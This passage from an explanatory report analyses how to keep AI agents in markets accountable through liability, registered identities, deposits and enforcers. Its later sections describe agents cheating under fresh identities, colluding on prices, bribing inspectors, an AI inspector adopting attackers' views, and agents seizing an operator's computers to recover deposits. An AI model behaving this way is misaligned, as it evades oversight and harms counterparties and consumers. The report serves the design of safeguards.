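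Liability gives owners a reason to be careful only if victims can find them. If an agent causes £1 million of damage and there is a 10% chance that anyone traces it to its owner, the owner's expected bill is £100,000. A selfish owner would refuse to spend £200,000 on preventing the accident, even though it would save others far more. Registering each agent under an identity linked to a responsible person would raise the chance of tracing it. But a company worth £5 million cannot pay £1 billion in damages even if it is traced, so liability may need compulsory insurance as well.

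Reputation also depends on agents keeping the same identity. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, agents kept the same number throughout, but software can easily return under a new name. An agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, so if a new identity costs less than that and others trust newcomers, it can profit by cheating in every round. Charging newcomers more for an identity prevents this, but also keeps out honest agents that can't afford the fee.

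Existing law mainly applies to the people and companies behind an agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An EU directive adopted the same year extends liability for defective products to software, including AI. These rules are less useful when a victim cannot identify the agent and so does not know which company to sue.

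### Supervised markets

A market operator could combine several of these tools by admitting only agents with known owners, recording their deals and holding a deposit from each. To enforce the contract in the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, it could take 2 points from each player in advance and give a defector's deposit to the other player. The operator would also need to act on complaints, which the "management" in the vending contest did not do.

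Checking agents one at a time isn't enough, because trouble can come from how they interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an electricity grid on which AI agents trade power. One risk it identifies is herding, in which trading agents act alike and make the market unstable. In another scenario, on social welfare, interacting systems end up scoring people although nobody set out to create a scoring system. An operator that keeps records of agents' conduct should therefore consider what those records reveal about the agents' owners.

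The tools that help agents cooperate can also help them collude, as Tewolde and colleagues warn. In the earlier example of two shops, undercutting raises a shop's profit from £200 to £300. A contract that made the undercutter pay its rival £150 would leave it with only £150, so the price would stay high. Courts refuse to enforce cartel contracts, but a mediator or an automated payment system might enforce one without identifying it as a cartel contract.

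Agents may not need a contract to collude. Darius and colleagues list *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement, as a risk in their electricity market. Calvano's pricing programs learned to do this in simulations. American cartel law requires an agreement, so it may not cover programs that never communicate. A supervisor would have to watch prices as well as messages, but high prices can have innocent causes, such as higher fuel costs.

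### Can the enforcer be trusted, and can it win?

A contract restrains a selfish agent only if it is likely enough to be enforced. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma must pay *X* if it defects, and the enforcer succeeds in collecting with probability *e*. A selfish agent then cooperates only when *eX* is above 1. If the payment is 2, the enforcer has to succeed more than half the time. If it is 10, the enforcer has to succeed only more than one time in ten, but the agent must have 10 that the enforcer can take. Countries often have no common enforcer, so an agent may be able to move to wherever the rules are weakest.

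Agents may also try to bribe the enforcer. Suppose an agent could gain 5 by cheating but faces a 50% chance of a fine of 20. The expected fine is 10, which is more than the gain, so the agent doesn't cheat. But if it can bribe the inspector for 3, it cheats and keeps 2, and raising the fine to 200 makes no difference. As agents become able to make larger gains, they can also afford larger bribes.

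An AI inspector might side with the agents it inspects even without a bribe. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the attackers' point of view when it reviewed the Hugging Face records. Using several different inspectors offers some protection. If an agent has a 20% chance of deceiving each of three inspectors independently, its chance of deceiving all three is 0.8%. But three copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, in which case the chance would stay close to 20%.

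Some agents might be strong enough to ignore the enforcer. The contract then fails however large the penalty, because *e* is zero. Deposits can still work against somewhat stronger agents, since the operator already has the money and doesn't have to force the agent to pay. But a deposit deters an agent only if it would gain less than the deposit by cheating, and an agent that can take over the operator's computers can also take its deposit back.
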